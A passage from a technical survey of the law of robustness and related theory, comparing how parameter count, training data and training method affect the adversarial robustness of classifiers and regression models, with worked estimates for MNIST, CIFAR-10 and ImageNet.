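Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a bump centered on each training point can fall to zero within a distance of 0.7 without overlapping the others. If each bump is as high as its point's label, the sum of the bumps fits every label exactly, with a slope of at most about 1.4. Storing the training points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 154 million for CIFAR-10.

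The construction also works with fewer parameters. Keeping only a quarter of the dimensions roughly halves the distances between points, so the bumps must be twice as steep. Using a quarter of the parameters therefore doubles the Lipschitz constant, as in the formula.

However, a new random point almost always lies outside every bump, where the function returns zero. This model is smooth and fits its training data perfectly, but it has learned nothing that applies to new data. Enough parameters are necessary for a smooth fit to noisy labels, but they don't guarantee robust accuracy on test images.

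### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST sweep of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising slowly at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, which gives an nd of 47 million. But digit images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so they replaced the pixel count with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then gives roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, which overlaps with the sizes at which robust accuracy rose in the sweep. One parameter per training image would give only tens of thousands, which is much further off.

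They describe the comparison as highly speculative. Published estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10, but nobody knows whether they measure the right quantity for this law. Because MNIST has few wrong labels, they tentatively use the few-percent error rate of good ordinary models as the noise level. Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images with a limit on how much each pixel could change, whereas the law concerns the fit to training labels and the total length of a change. The jump at 200,000 parameters also lies below the whole predicted range. This is consistent with the law, which for an nd of 10⁶ allows a network of that size to have a Lipschitz constant as low as about 2.

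Bubeck and Sellke based their estimate for ImageNet on 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, and assumed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. They estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

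That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Most robustness experiments use 1.28 million images. With an effective dimension of 2,000, nd is 2.6 billion, but with the published estimate of about 40, it is only 51 million, which is fewer parameters than a ViT-B has. The published estimate may be too low for this purpose, because isoperimetry also depends on how widely the data are spread. Halving the radius of a sphere, for example, has the same effect as quadrupling its dimension. Because the estimate can range from 51 million to 100 billion parameters, it cannot show whether current networks are too small.

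### The estimate for CIFAR-10

The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives the values below for WRN-34-10, with 46 million parameters, and WRN-70-16, with 267 million. The effective dimension of 30 is an illustrative figure between the published estimates for MNIST and ImageNet.

| Distinct training images | Dimension | nd | √(nd/p), 46M parameters | √(nd/p), 267M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 1.8 | 0.76 |
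| 50,000 | 30 | 1.5 million | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| 50 million | 3,072 | 154 billion | 58 | 24 |
| 50 million | 30 | 1.5 billion | 5.7 | 2.4 |

With the full pixel count and no extra images, the smaller network has fewer than nd parameters and the larger one has more. With an effective dimension of 30, both have far more than nd parameters. Adding 50 million synthetic images raises nd a thousandfold, so both networks then have fewer than nd parameters.

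These values show how the bound scales, but the theorem guarantees much less. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divides the bound by 512 and multiplies the parameter count by a logarithm of at least 3.9. For the smaller network on the original images, the guaranteed minimum is then at most 0.0018, a thousandth of the value in the table. Bubeck and Sellke allow the data to consist of several clusters, each with isoperimetry, but with their published constants, 50,000 images are enough for only one cluster. The law therefore does not rule out any real CIFAR-10 network.

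A Lipschitz constant of 1 is also stricter than the usual attack requires. CIFAR-10 pixel values typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the brightness scale, so changing every pixel by 8/255 moves an image by about an eighth of its distance from the average image. A score of +1 stays positive under such a change if the Lipschitz constant is below 8. Even when d counts all 3,072 dimensions, √(nd/p) falls to 8 at 2.4 million parameters.

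Once p exceeds nd, the bound is below the level that a smooth function can reach, so it gives no reason to expect further gains from size. Bubeck and Sellke did not prove this; it is an inference from the formula. If it is right, the threshold size should grow in proportion to the number of distinct training images, which fits the hypothesis that data limits the useful size of a network. The bound also never rises with p, so it cannot explain a reversal.

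Experiments on CIFAR-10 don't show where this threshold lies. Huang, Lu and colleagues' standard WideResNets gained little robustness between 36 and 267 million parameters, with no clear break near 154 million. The narrower layout that Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled up gained much less robustness above 4 million parameters than below, which would be consistent with a lower effective dimension. But changes in the best robustness weight or in overfitting could produce the same curve.

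### Avoiding the bound by not fitting the noise

Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law need not apply to a model if training stops once its error reaches the noise level. They see the early stopping experiments of Rice, Wong and Kolter as support for this. But in those experiments, quadrupling the parameters of a WRN-28-10 lowered robust error by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint. If the networks had not yet fitted the noise at that point, the law cannot explain the gain.

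The same problem arises with large synthetic datasets. A network that sees almost every image only once has little chance to memorise the noise in the labels. The law may then not apply, and the last two rows of the table would greatly overstate how many parameters the network needs. Most of the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained for their scaling laws probably saw almost every image only once.

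Compressing a large network after training does not avoid the bound. For a network that keeps only s of its p weights, Bubeck and Sellke prove a similar bound in which s replaces p, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of p. The same reasoning covers distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one. Some experiments suggest that pruning may still help training find a better small network, but the result cannot be much smoother than the bound allows for its final size. Peter says that Kumar, Luo and Sellke later refined this result by counting the information that the choice of remaining weights contains about the training data.

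The law also gives little guidance on depth. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke derive a bound of order √(nd/(Dp)), which appears to favour depth over width. But the dependence on depth almost disappears unless the product of the layers' largest possible effects is extremely large. They know of no network in which depth provides this advantage, so the bound is not evidence for the deeper, narrower networks that did well in experiments.

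### Data without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. This bound does not include the input dimension because it must also hold for datasets that vary in only a few directions. If all the inputs lie along a line, for example, the number of pixels in each one makes no difference.

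They conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. They cite CIFAR-10 networks with a million parameters and ImageNet networks with 10 to 100 million that fit their training data robustly. These examples suggest that real images need far fewer parameters than the pixel count implies. The theorem alone cannot show this, because its lower bound is weaker but covers more kinds of data, and the stronger bound could still hold for some of them.

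Peter studied an intermediate case, in which large deviations from the mean are rare but less so than under isoperimetry. The original bound still holds if the parameter count, multiplied by its logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. On CIFAR-10, this covers only networks with fewer than about 800,000 parameters. For larger networks, the guaranteed bound weakens to order n√d/p, and Peter constructed data for which this weakening occurs. The parameter count at which the bound reaches 1 then drops from nd to n√d, or from 154 million to about 2.8 million on CIFAR-10.

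Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for a model of any size. On a line of length 1, 101 evenly spaced points are 0.01 apart, so a function that fits neighbours labelled +1 and −1 must have a slope of at least 200 somewhere between them, however many parameters it has. In a square, the same spacing requires about 10,000 points, and each further dimension multiplies that number by about 100.

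They describe this as a way big data hurts robustness, and suggest that shrinking the training set or adding input dimensions may help. The effect is negligible for images. With 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.007 for a billion. Even with an effective dimension of 30, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 50 million images raises n^(1/d) only from 1.4 to 1.8. In experiments, larger training sets have made image classifiers more robust, so this bound is no reason to use fewer images.

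### When extra parameters are enough

Whether a large network reaches the smoothness the law allows depends on which of its parameters are trained. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied two simplified kinds of network. In one, a random features model, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output weights are trained. These models stayed sensitive to perturbations at every size. Hassani and Javanmard analysed a model of this kind in which extra parameters can reduce robustness on new data.

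Neural tangent kernel models, which describe lazy training, did better. With an activation function that gives the same output for x and −x, they reached the smoothness the law allows once they had about nd parameters. Peter notes that these results depend on the measure of sensitivity and apply to high-dimensional models. Lazy training also doesn't guarantee robustness, since Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved that many lazily trained networks are easy to attack.

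### A law for classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns functions with continuous outputs, but a classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant of the classifier's scores can also change without any label changing. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Perturbation stability, by contrast, is a share of images.

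They prove that if a classifier's training error is lower than the best error that any classifier in its class can achieve on new data, by a margin τ, then its average distance S satisfies

$$S \lesssim \frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

This leaves out constants and a small term of order 1/√d, and assumes at least as many parameters as training examples. As before, an average distance of about 1 requires roughly nd parameters. The simplest version covers a finite set of classifiers, such as networks whose weights have limited precision. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues use a stricter measure, the winning score's lead divided by the scores' Lipschitz constant.

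They tested this on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and on convolutional networks. They used ordinary training until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. To estimate the distance to the boundary, they attacked each test image with perturbations of increasing length, up to 2.0, and recorded the shortest that changed the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar curve.

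Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the distance levels off because the best possible classifier also has a limited average distance, and exceeding that limit would reduce accuracy. Test accuracy was only around 50%, far below what other networks achieve, so they apply the argument to the best classifier that a fully connected network could represent, which nobody has identified.

The law itself does not explain the plateau, because the limit √(p/(nd)) rises more than fivefold over the range tested. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks grew from a calculated 1.2 million parameters at width 256 to about 36 million at width 2,048, which is less than a quarter of nd. The plateau could arise because a lower effective dimension places the threshold within this range, or because the training data or architecture limits robustness. The measurement may also have flattened the curve slightly, because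 von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2.0 when no attack succeeded. This happened mainly with the largest networks, though for fewer than 10% of images.

Training time affected the results too. On MNIST, the average distance to the decision boundary in eight-layer networks at first fell as width increased. The narrowest networks had taken up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy and the widest only two, so the narrow ones had more time to move the boundary away from the training images. When von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven epochs, the distance rose with width throughout. The distance can therefore fall with size simply because larger networks stop training earlier.

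Von Berg and colleagues found another fall in average distance on artificial data with 784 dimensions and a simple linear rule for the labels, even though every network trained for the same number of epochs. The average distance rose with network width and then levelled off when the data had little spread, but it fell at the largest widths when the data had much more spread and so weaker isoperimetry. More spread loosens the law's upper limit on distance, so this fall is consistent with the law but doesn't follow from it. They say that confirming the effect would take more network widths and more complex datasets.

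### From training fit to robustness on new data

Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between their law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it by comparing a model's robust loss on training and test data. Let R be its mean squared error on unmodified training data, and let an attacker change each input by a total length of at most ε. The attack can change the output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lε)². The test loss cannot be below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. Therefore

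$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

Suppose the noise level is 0.10, the training loss is 0.04 and ε is 0.05. A model with L = 1 has a robust training loss of at most 0.0625 and a robust test loss of at least 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.0375. With L = 3, the limit on the robust training loss rises to 0.1225, and the formula no longer guarantees a gap. A smooth model that has memorised noise must therefore have a lower robust loss on its training data than on new data. This gap doesn't mean that its test robustness is poor, because even a perfect predictor of the true values would have a test loss of 0.10.

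More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower limits on the Lipschitz constant. For all smooth functions, the limit is of order n^(1/d), as in Wu, Huang and Zhang's result. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the limit also depends on ε. This second limit requires τ to exceed a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so the limit probably does not apply to images unless the unspecified constant is small. Neither limit depends on the number of parameters, p. More and colleagues note that p enters only with an additional assumption such as isoperimetry, so their results do not show how robustness on new data changes as a network grows.

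## Mathematical models in which extra parameters reduce robustness

The law of robustness cannot predict that extra parameters will reduce robustness, because its limit on smoothness only loosens as a network grows. Some theorists have instead studied models simple enough that they can calculate the error on new data exactly. In several of these models, error under attack rises with the number of parameters, at least over part of the range.

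### A network with a random first layer

The most detailed result concerns the random features model, the two-layer network with a fixed first layer that Bombari and colleagues also studied. Each of its N hidden units compares the input x with a random direction w, and training sets only the weights θ that combine the units' outputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\sigma(w_\ell\cdot x)$$

The model therefore has N trained parameters. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, chose it partly because N can change while the number of inputs, d, stays fixed. In a linear model, the number of parameters equals the number of inputs. Their activation function σ is a ReLU shifted down by about 0.4, which makes its average output zero.

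Each input x consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The correct answer is the weighted sum β·x, where β has length 1, and the label is this sum plus normal noise with variance τ². An attacker can move a test input a distance of at most ε. The adversarial error is the mean squared difference between the network's output on the moved input and the original label. Adversarial training minimises the same quantity on n training examples.

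Hassani and Javanmard let N, n and d grow without limit while keeping the ratios between them fixed. In this limit the adversarial error no longer depends on which examples and random directions were drawn, and they calculate it by solving an optimisation problem in five variables. To check that the limit describes finite networks, they trained several by gradient descent with d = 100, n = 300 and a noise variance of 0.5, and the measured errors closely matched the calculated curves.

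With three training examples per input dimension (n/d = 3), the best size depends on the attack:

| Attack strength | Noise variance | Size with the lowest adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.5 | unlimited N |
| ε up to 0.5 | 0 | a finite N, larger than n |
| ε up to 0.05 | 0.5 | a finite N, larger than n |
| ε of 1 or more | all three levels tested | N close to zero |

Without an attacker, the error peaks at N = n and then falls to its lowest value as N grows, which is the usual double descent. Under a weak attack, the error after the peak falls to a minimum at some N above n and then slowly rises. A stronger attack also moves the peak to a larger N.

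A network with almost no hidden units always outputs zero, which gives an error of 1 + τ². With ε at 1 or more, the error under adversarial training rises as the network grows, peaks and falls again, but stays above 1 + τ² at every larger size.

More data lowered the best ratio of parameters to examples, N/n. At ε = 0.1 and one noise level, the error rose with N/n across the whole plotted range when n/d was 100 or 1,000. At another noise level, the best N was below n once n/d reached 10. These curves do not show whether the best N itself rises or falls with n, because a lower ratio can still mean a larger network when there are more examples. When n/d is 1,000, a ratio of 0.01 already allows ten hidden units per input dimension.

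### Why extra units can raise the error

For large d, the worst error an attacker can cause on one input is the ordinary error plus ε times the length of the network's gradient there. If M is the typical (root mean square) ordinary error and G the typical gradient length, the adversarial error is about

$$M^2 + 1.6\,\varepsilon M G + \varepsilon^2G^2$$

Extra units reduce the ordinary error. The correct rule is linear, so the bend in each ReLU only adds error, but these errors average out over many units. When N is much larger than d, the bends add an error of about 0.36d/N to a network that reproduces β with the smallest possible weights.

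Extra units also make it easier to fit the noise in the training labels. Suppose a small network has M = 0.6 on both training and new data, and G = 1. At ε = 0.1, its adversarial error is 0.47 on both. A larger network could fit some of the noise, which lowers M on the training data to 0.3 but raises G to 1.3. Its adversarial error on the training data falls to 0.17, so minimizing that error leads to this fit. On new data, M is still 0.6 because the noise is different, and the adversarial error rises from 0.47 to 0.50. G stays high on new data because the gradient length is nearly the same at almost all inputs, as Hassani and Javanmard prove.

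### When the attack changes the right answer

The results for strong attacks are less relevant to images than they look. At ε = 1, an attacker can move the input along β and change the correct answer by 1, which is as much as the answer typically varies between inputs, but the error is still measured against the original label.

The formula above gives the error of the perfect rule, f(x) = β·x, for which M = τ and G = 1. At ε = 1 and without noise, its adversarial error is 1, the same as for a rule that always answers zero. With a noise variance of 0.5, the perfect rule's error is 2.63 and the zero rule's is 1.5. The best linear rule in that case improves on the zero rule by less than 0.001. Above ε of about 1.25, no linear rule does better than the zero rule at any noise level. If a trained network does worse than the zero rule under such an attack, it has failed at a task where almost no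 improvement on that rule was possible.

The weak-attack results do not have this problem, but they still come from a network whose hidden units have fixed directions, so training cannot turn a unit towards a useful pattern or away from a misleading one. In the limit, the network has the same adversarial error as a linear model given noisy combinations of the inputs. The fixed directions may matter, because the models that Bombari and colleagues found to become smooth with size also adjust their first layer.

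The linear rule also leaves out a possible benefit of size. Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classifiers need extra capacity to bend their decision boundaries, but the linear rule's boundary is flat.

### Linear models

Earlier calculations for linear regression had pointed the same way. In a linear model each parameter belongs to one input, so the model can gain parameters only by gaining inputs. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, showed that the adversarial training loss is the average of

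$$\tfrac12\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

Large weights therefore add more to the adversarial training loss as ε grows, much as they would under an explicit penalty. Moderate adversarial training lowered the error on unmodified inputs when the model had more parameters than training examples, but adversarial training soon raised that error when there were ten examples per parameter.

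Javanmard and colleagues also found double descent in the clean error of adversarially trained models. The error peaked near one parameter per example for small ε, and the peak moved to larger models as ε grew. The error was lowest for a model with fewer parameters than examples. Ordinary linear regression shows the same pattern in this setting, so the result is weak evidence that size harms robustness in particular.

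Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, excluded label noise and attacks that change the right answer. Their attacker can move an input only at right angles to the true weight vector, so the correct value stays the same. They compared the smallest-weight model that fits every training example with one trained with a ridge penalty on the squared length of the weights. The penalised model had a lower adversarial error, and the best penalty grew with the number of parameters per example.

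This happens because the effect of an error under attack depends on its direction. The model's weights have two parts, one along the true vector and one at right angles to it. An error in either part does the same harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit only the part at right angles.

If the true vector has length 1 and there are twice as many parameters as examples, the smallest-weight exact fit recovers half of the true vector on average. Its squared error is 0.25 along the true direction and 0.25 at right angles to it, for a clean error of 0.50. At ε = 0.4, its adversarial error is 0.77. Shrinking all its weights by 20%, a simple stand-in for the penalty, raises the first squared error to 0.36 and lowers the second to 0.16. The clean error rises slightly to 0.52, but the adversarial error falls to 0.73. The shrunken model no longer fits its training data exactly, even though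 every label was correct.

The same happened in adversarially trained linear classifiers with 1,000 examples and eight parameters per example. A small enough penalty let the classifier get every perturbed training example right, but reducing the penalty well beyond that point made it worse on new ones. Stopping training early helped, as did keeping a larger penalty. The usual perturbations moved about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which creates the kind of label noise that Dong and colleagues blame for robust overfitting. But Donhauser and colleagues still found overfitting when they allowed only perturbations that could not move an example across the boundary, so label noise cannot be the only cause, at least in linear models.

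In one experiment, flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible lowered the adversarial error of unpenalised classifiers. A well-chosen penalty worked better than flipping labels. These results suggest that the harm comes from fitting the training data perfectly. Extra parameters make a perfect fit possible, but a penalty can prevent it at any model size.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

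*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) applies a similar restriction on the attacker to models that can gain parameters without gaining inputs. The label depends on d hidden numbers, and the classifier receives p noisy features computed from them, so raising p adds parameters without enlarging the task. Earlier work has shown that this set-up is equivalent to a random features model in the limit of large n, p and d.

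The attacker changes the hidden numbers. A "consistent" attack leaves the true score unchanged, so any new mistake is the classifier's own. The analysis tracks three kinds of error as p/n grows:

| Error | What it counts | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | mistakes under any attack within ε | flat or slightly higher |
| Consistent robust error | mistakes under consistent attacks, including inputs already misclassified | lower |
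| Consistent boundary error | correct answers that a consistent attack turns into mistakes | flat or slightly higher |

The last two rows are compatible because the consistent robust error is the clean error plus the consistent boundary error. Larger classifiers lost slightly more of their correct answers to attack, but the increase was smaller than their gain in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between clean accuracy and stability when they widened image classifiers.

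At extreme sizes both trends reverse. The clean error starts to rise and the boundary error falls, partly because there are fewer correct answers left for an attack to change. At a rescaled attack strength of 1, the boundary error falls by 0.39 points for each point the clean error rises, so the consistent robust error rises by 0.61 points. These changes become very small as p grows, so the robust error rises slowly.

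The harm is much milder here than in the random features results of Hassani and Javanmard. The 2025 analysis covers classification and theirs covers regression, but the training also differs. The 2025 analysis uses the best weight penalty and training attack strength at each size, while Hassani and Javanmard use no extra penalty. Some of the harm in their curves may therefore come from untuned training settings, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Two-layer ReLU networks with a trained first layer showed the same general trends on the same kind of data, so the pattern does not seem to depend on fixing that layer.

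### Theory in which width or capacity helps

Other models predict that size helps, or that it does so only past a certain point. Zhu and colleagues studied how much a network's output changes, on average, when its input moves in a random direction. For a lazily trained network with L layers of width m and the common initialisation σ² = 2/m, the part of their upper limit that depends on width is proportional to

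$$\sqrt{L^3m}\;e^{-m/L^3}$$

This term first rises with width because of the square root, then falls towards zero as the exponential dominates, leaving only a constant. Wu and colleagues' bound, by contrast, keeps growing with the square root of width.

If the unspecified constants are ignored, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at m = L³/2, which is a width of 32 for four layers and 500 for ten. Zhu and colleagues call the two sides of the peak underparameterised and overparameterised. But the formula does not include the number of training examples, so the peak's position depends on depth, not on whether the network has more parameters than training examples.

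In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and between 2 and 10 layers, average sensitivity first rose and then fell as width increased. This happened at every depth. The experiments also confirmed that depth raises sensitivity with σ² = 2/m and lowers it with σ² = 1/m.

The second setting is a two-layer network whose weights start very small and change a great deal during training. Here, extra width helped throughout. The proof covers only the early part of training and widths far above the square of the number of examples. The network's outputs are also tiny at that stage, so even a small change in them can flip a label. In the MNIST experiments, these networks were less sensitive than lazily trained ones, and their sensitivity fell further as width increased.

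None of this directly contradicts the results for adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and measured random perturbations. These rarely point in the direction that does the most damage, so a network can have low average sensitivity and still be easy to attack.

The theory in *Bigger Is Safer* favours capacity more strongly, but for a different kind of threat. It concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The theoretical model has a single layer of simplified attention, and each prompt contains K examples of a linear regression task with d inputs. The adversary changes the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ and leaves the individual inputs alone. If each attention head has dimension m, the extra error is at most about

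$$C\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+\frac{\rho^2}{2\sqrt K}$$

where C does not depend on ρ, m or K. While the term with m dominates, the shift that the model can tolerate grows with √m. In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, it grew as m to the power 0.453, so quadrupling m multiplied it by about 1.9 instead of 2.

The other term does not shrink as m grows. With 100 examples in the prompt and an allowed extra error of 1, the bound cannot guarantee tolerance of a shift larger than about 4.5, however large the attention heads are. Making them larger eventually stops improving the guarantee unless the prompt also gets longer. This resembles the idea that data limits the useful size of an image classifier, although here the examples are in a prompt rather than a training set.

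### A robust model need not fit the noise

The law of robustness is compatible with the random features results, in which extra parameters reduce robustness. The law applies to models whose error on noisy training data is below the noise level, the lowest average error possible on new data. Such models need many parameters to have a small Lipschitz constant, but the law does not require a robust model to fit the noise.

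In the earlier double descent example, the labels are 0.1 at x = 1 and −0.1 at x = 1.1, and the true value is 0. A differentiable function that fits both labels must have a slope of at least 2 in magnitude somewhere between the two points. The constant function 0 has one parameter and zero slope, so an attacker cannot change its output. Its error on each label is 0.1, which equals the noise.

Adversarial training for regression pushes a model towards the second kind of solution because it penalizes steep slopes as well as prediction errors. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a smaller model may have a small Lipschitz constant because it fits its training data imperfectly. Their results are compatible with the law, because larger models can be smoother among those that fit the noise, while the most robust model overall may be a smaller one that does not fit the noise.

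Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that fitting the noise in training labels harms robustness whatever the architecture. If an attacker can move a test input onto a training input, a model that fits the training data exactly returns that input's label, noise included, and the attacker can choose the worst label within reach. The lower bound on adversarial error therefore includes the largest squared noise among the nearby training points, after allowing for how far the model may miss each label. A model avoids this added error if it misses the labels by a large enough margin, which grows slowly with the number of training examples.

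They illustrated the effect with 80 noisy points around the curve x³ − x, for inputs between −2 and 2.

| Method | Error without attack | Error when inputs can move by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local curve, no exact fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each label at the training points | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Kernel method with an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer network with an exact fit and the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

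The first two methods differ only at the 80 training points, and a random test input almost never equals one of them, so the methods have identical errors without an attack. When an attacker can move inputs by 0.05, the second method's error is about three times the first's.

When a model fits its training data exactly, more data can make it perform worse under attack, because the attacker can reach more noisy labels. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. If n training points are spread over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, about nr^d of them lie within reach of an attack of size r. Once that number passes about 1, the error no longer shrinks towards zero as data accumulates. At larger values, the lower bound on the error grows with the logarithm of nr^d, and a model that fits the noise eventually does worse than one that always outputs zero.

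This mechanism probably does not apply directly to photographs. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are much too far apart for the usual attack to turn one into another, though the output of a network that fits noisy labels may still change sharply between them. The theorem also concerns regression with squared error, where adversarial training rules out a close fit. A classifier can still label every perturbed training image correctly, as Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network nearly did.

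### Assumptions and predictions

The models differ in what grows, how training works and what the attacker may do. The last row gives the law of robustness for comparison.

| Source | Model and training | Attack or measure | What grows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassani and Javanmard | random first layer, linear rule, adversarial training without another penalty | any shift up to ε | hidden units | under weak attacks with little noise, error is lowest at a finite size; under strong attacks, always answering zero is better |
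| Javanmard and colleagues | linear regression, adversarial training | error on unmodified inputs | inputs and parameters together | error is lowest with fewer parameters than examples |
| Donhauser and colleagues | linear models, labels without noise | shifts that keep the true answer | inputs and parameters together | an exact fit is less robust than a penalised one |
| *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* | noisy features, tuned adversarial training | shifts that keep the true score | features | total error falls, then rises slightly at extreme sizes |
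| Zhu and colleagues | lazy training on ordinary inputs | average effect of random shifts | width | sensitivity rises, falls and levels off |
| Zhu and colleagues | two layers, tiny starting weights, early training | average effect of random shifts | width | sensitivity falls |
| *Bigger Is Safer* | one layer of simplified attention | change in the distribution of tasks | attention head dimension | tolerance grows with the square root of the dimension, until prompt length limits the guarantee |
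| Peng and Yang | any regression model that closely fits noisy labels | any shift up to r | training examples | error can rise with more data, at any number of parameters |
| Bubeck and Sellke | any model that fits noisy labels below the noise level, with bounded parameters | Lipschitz constant | parameters | a smooth fit needs about nd parameters |
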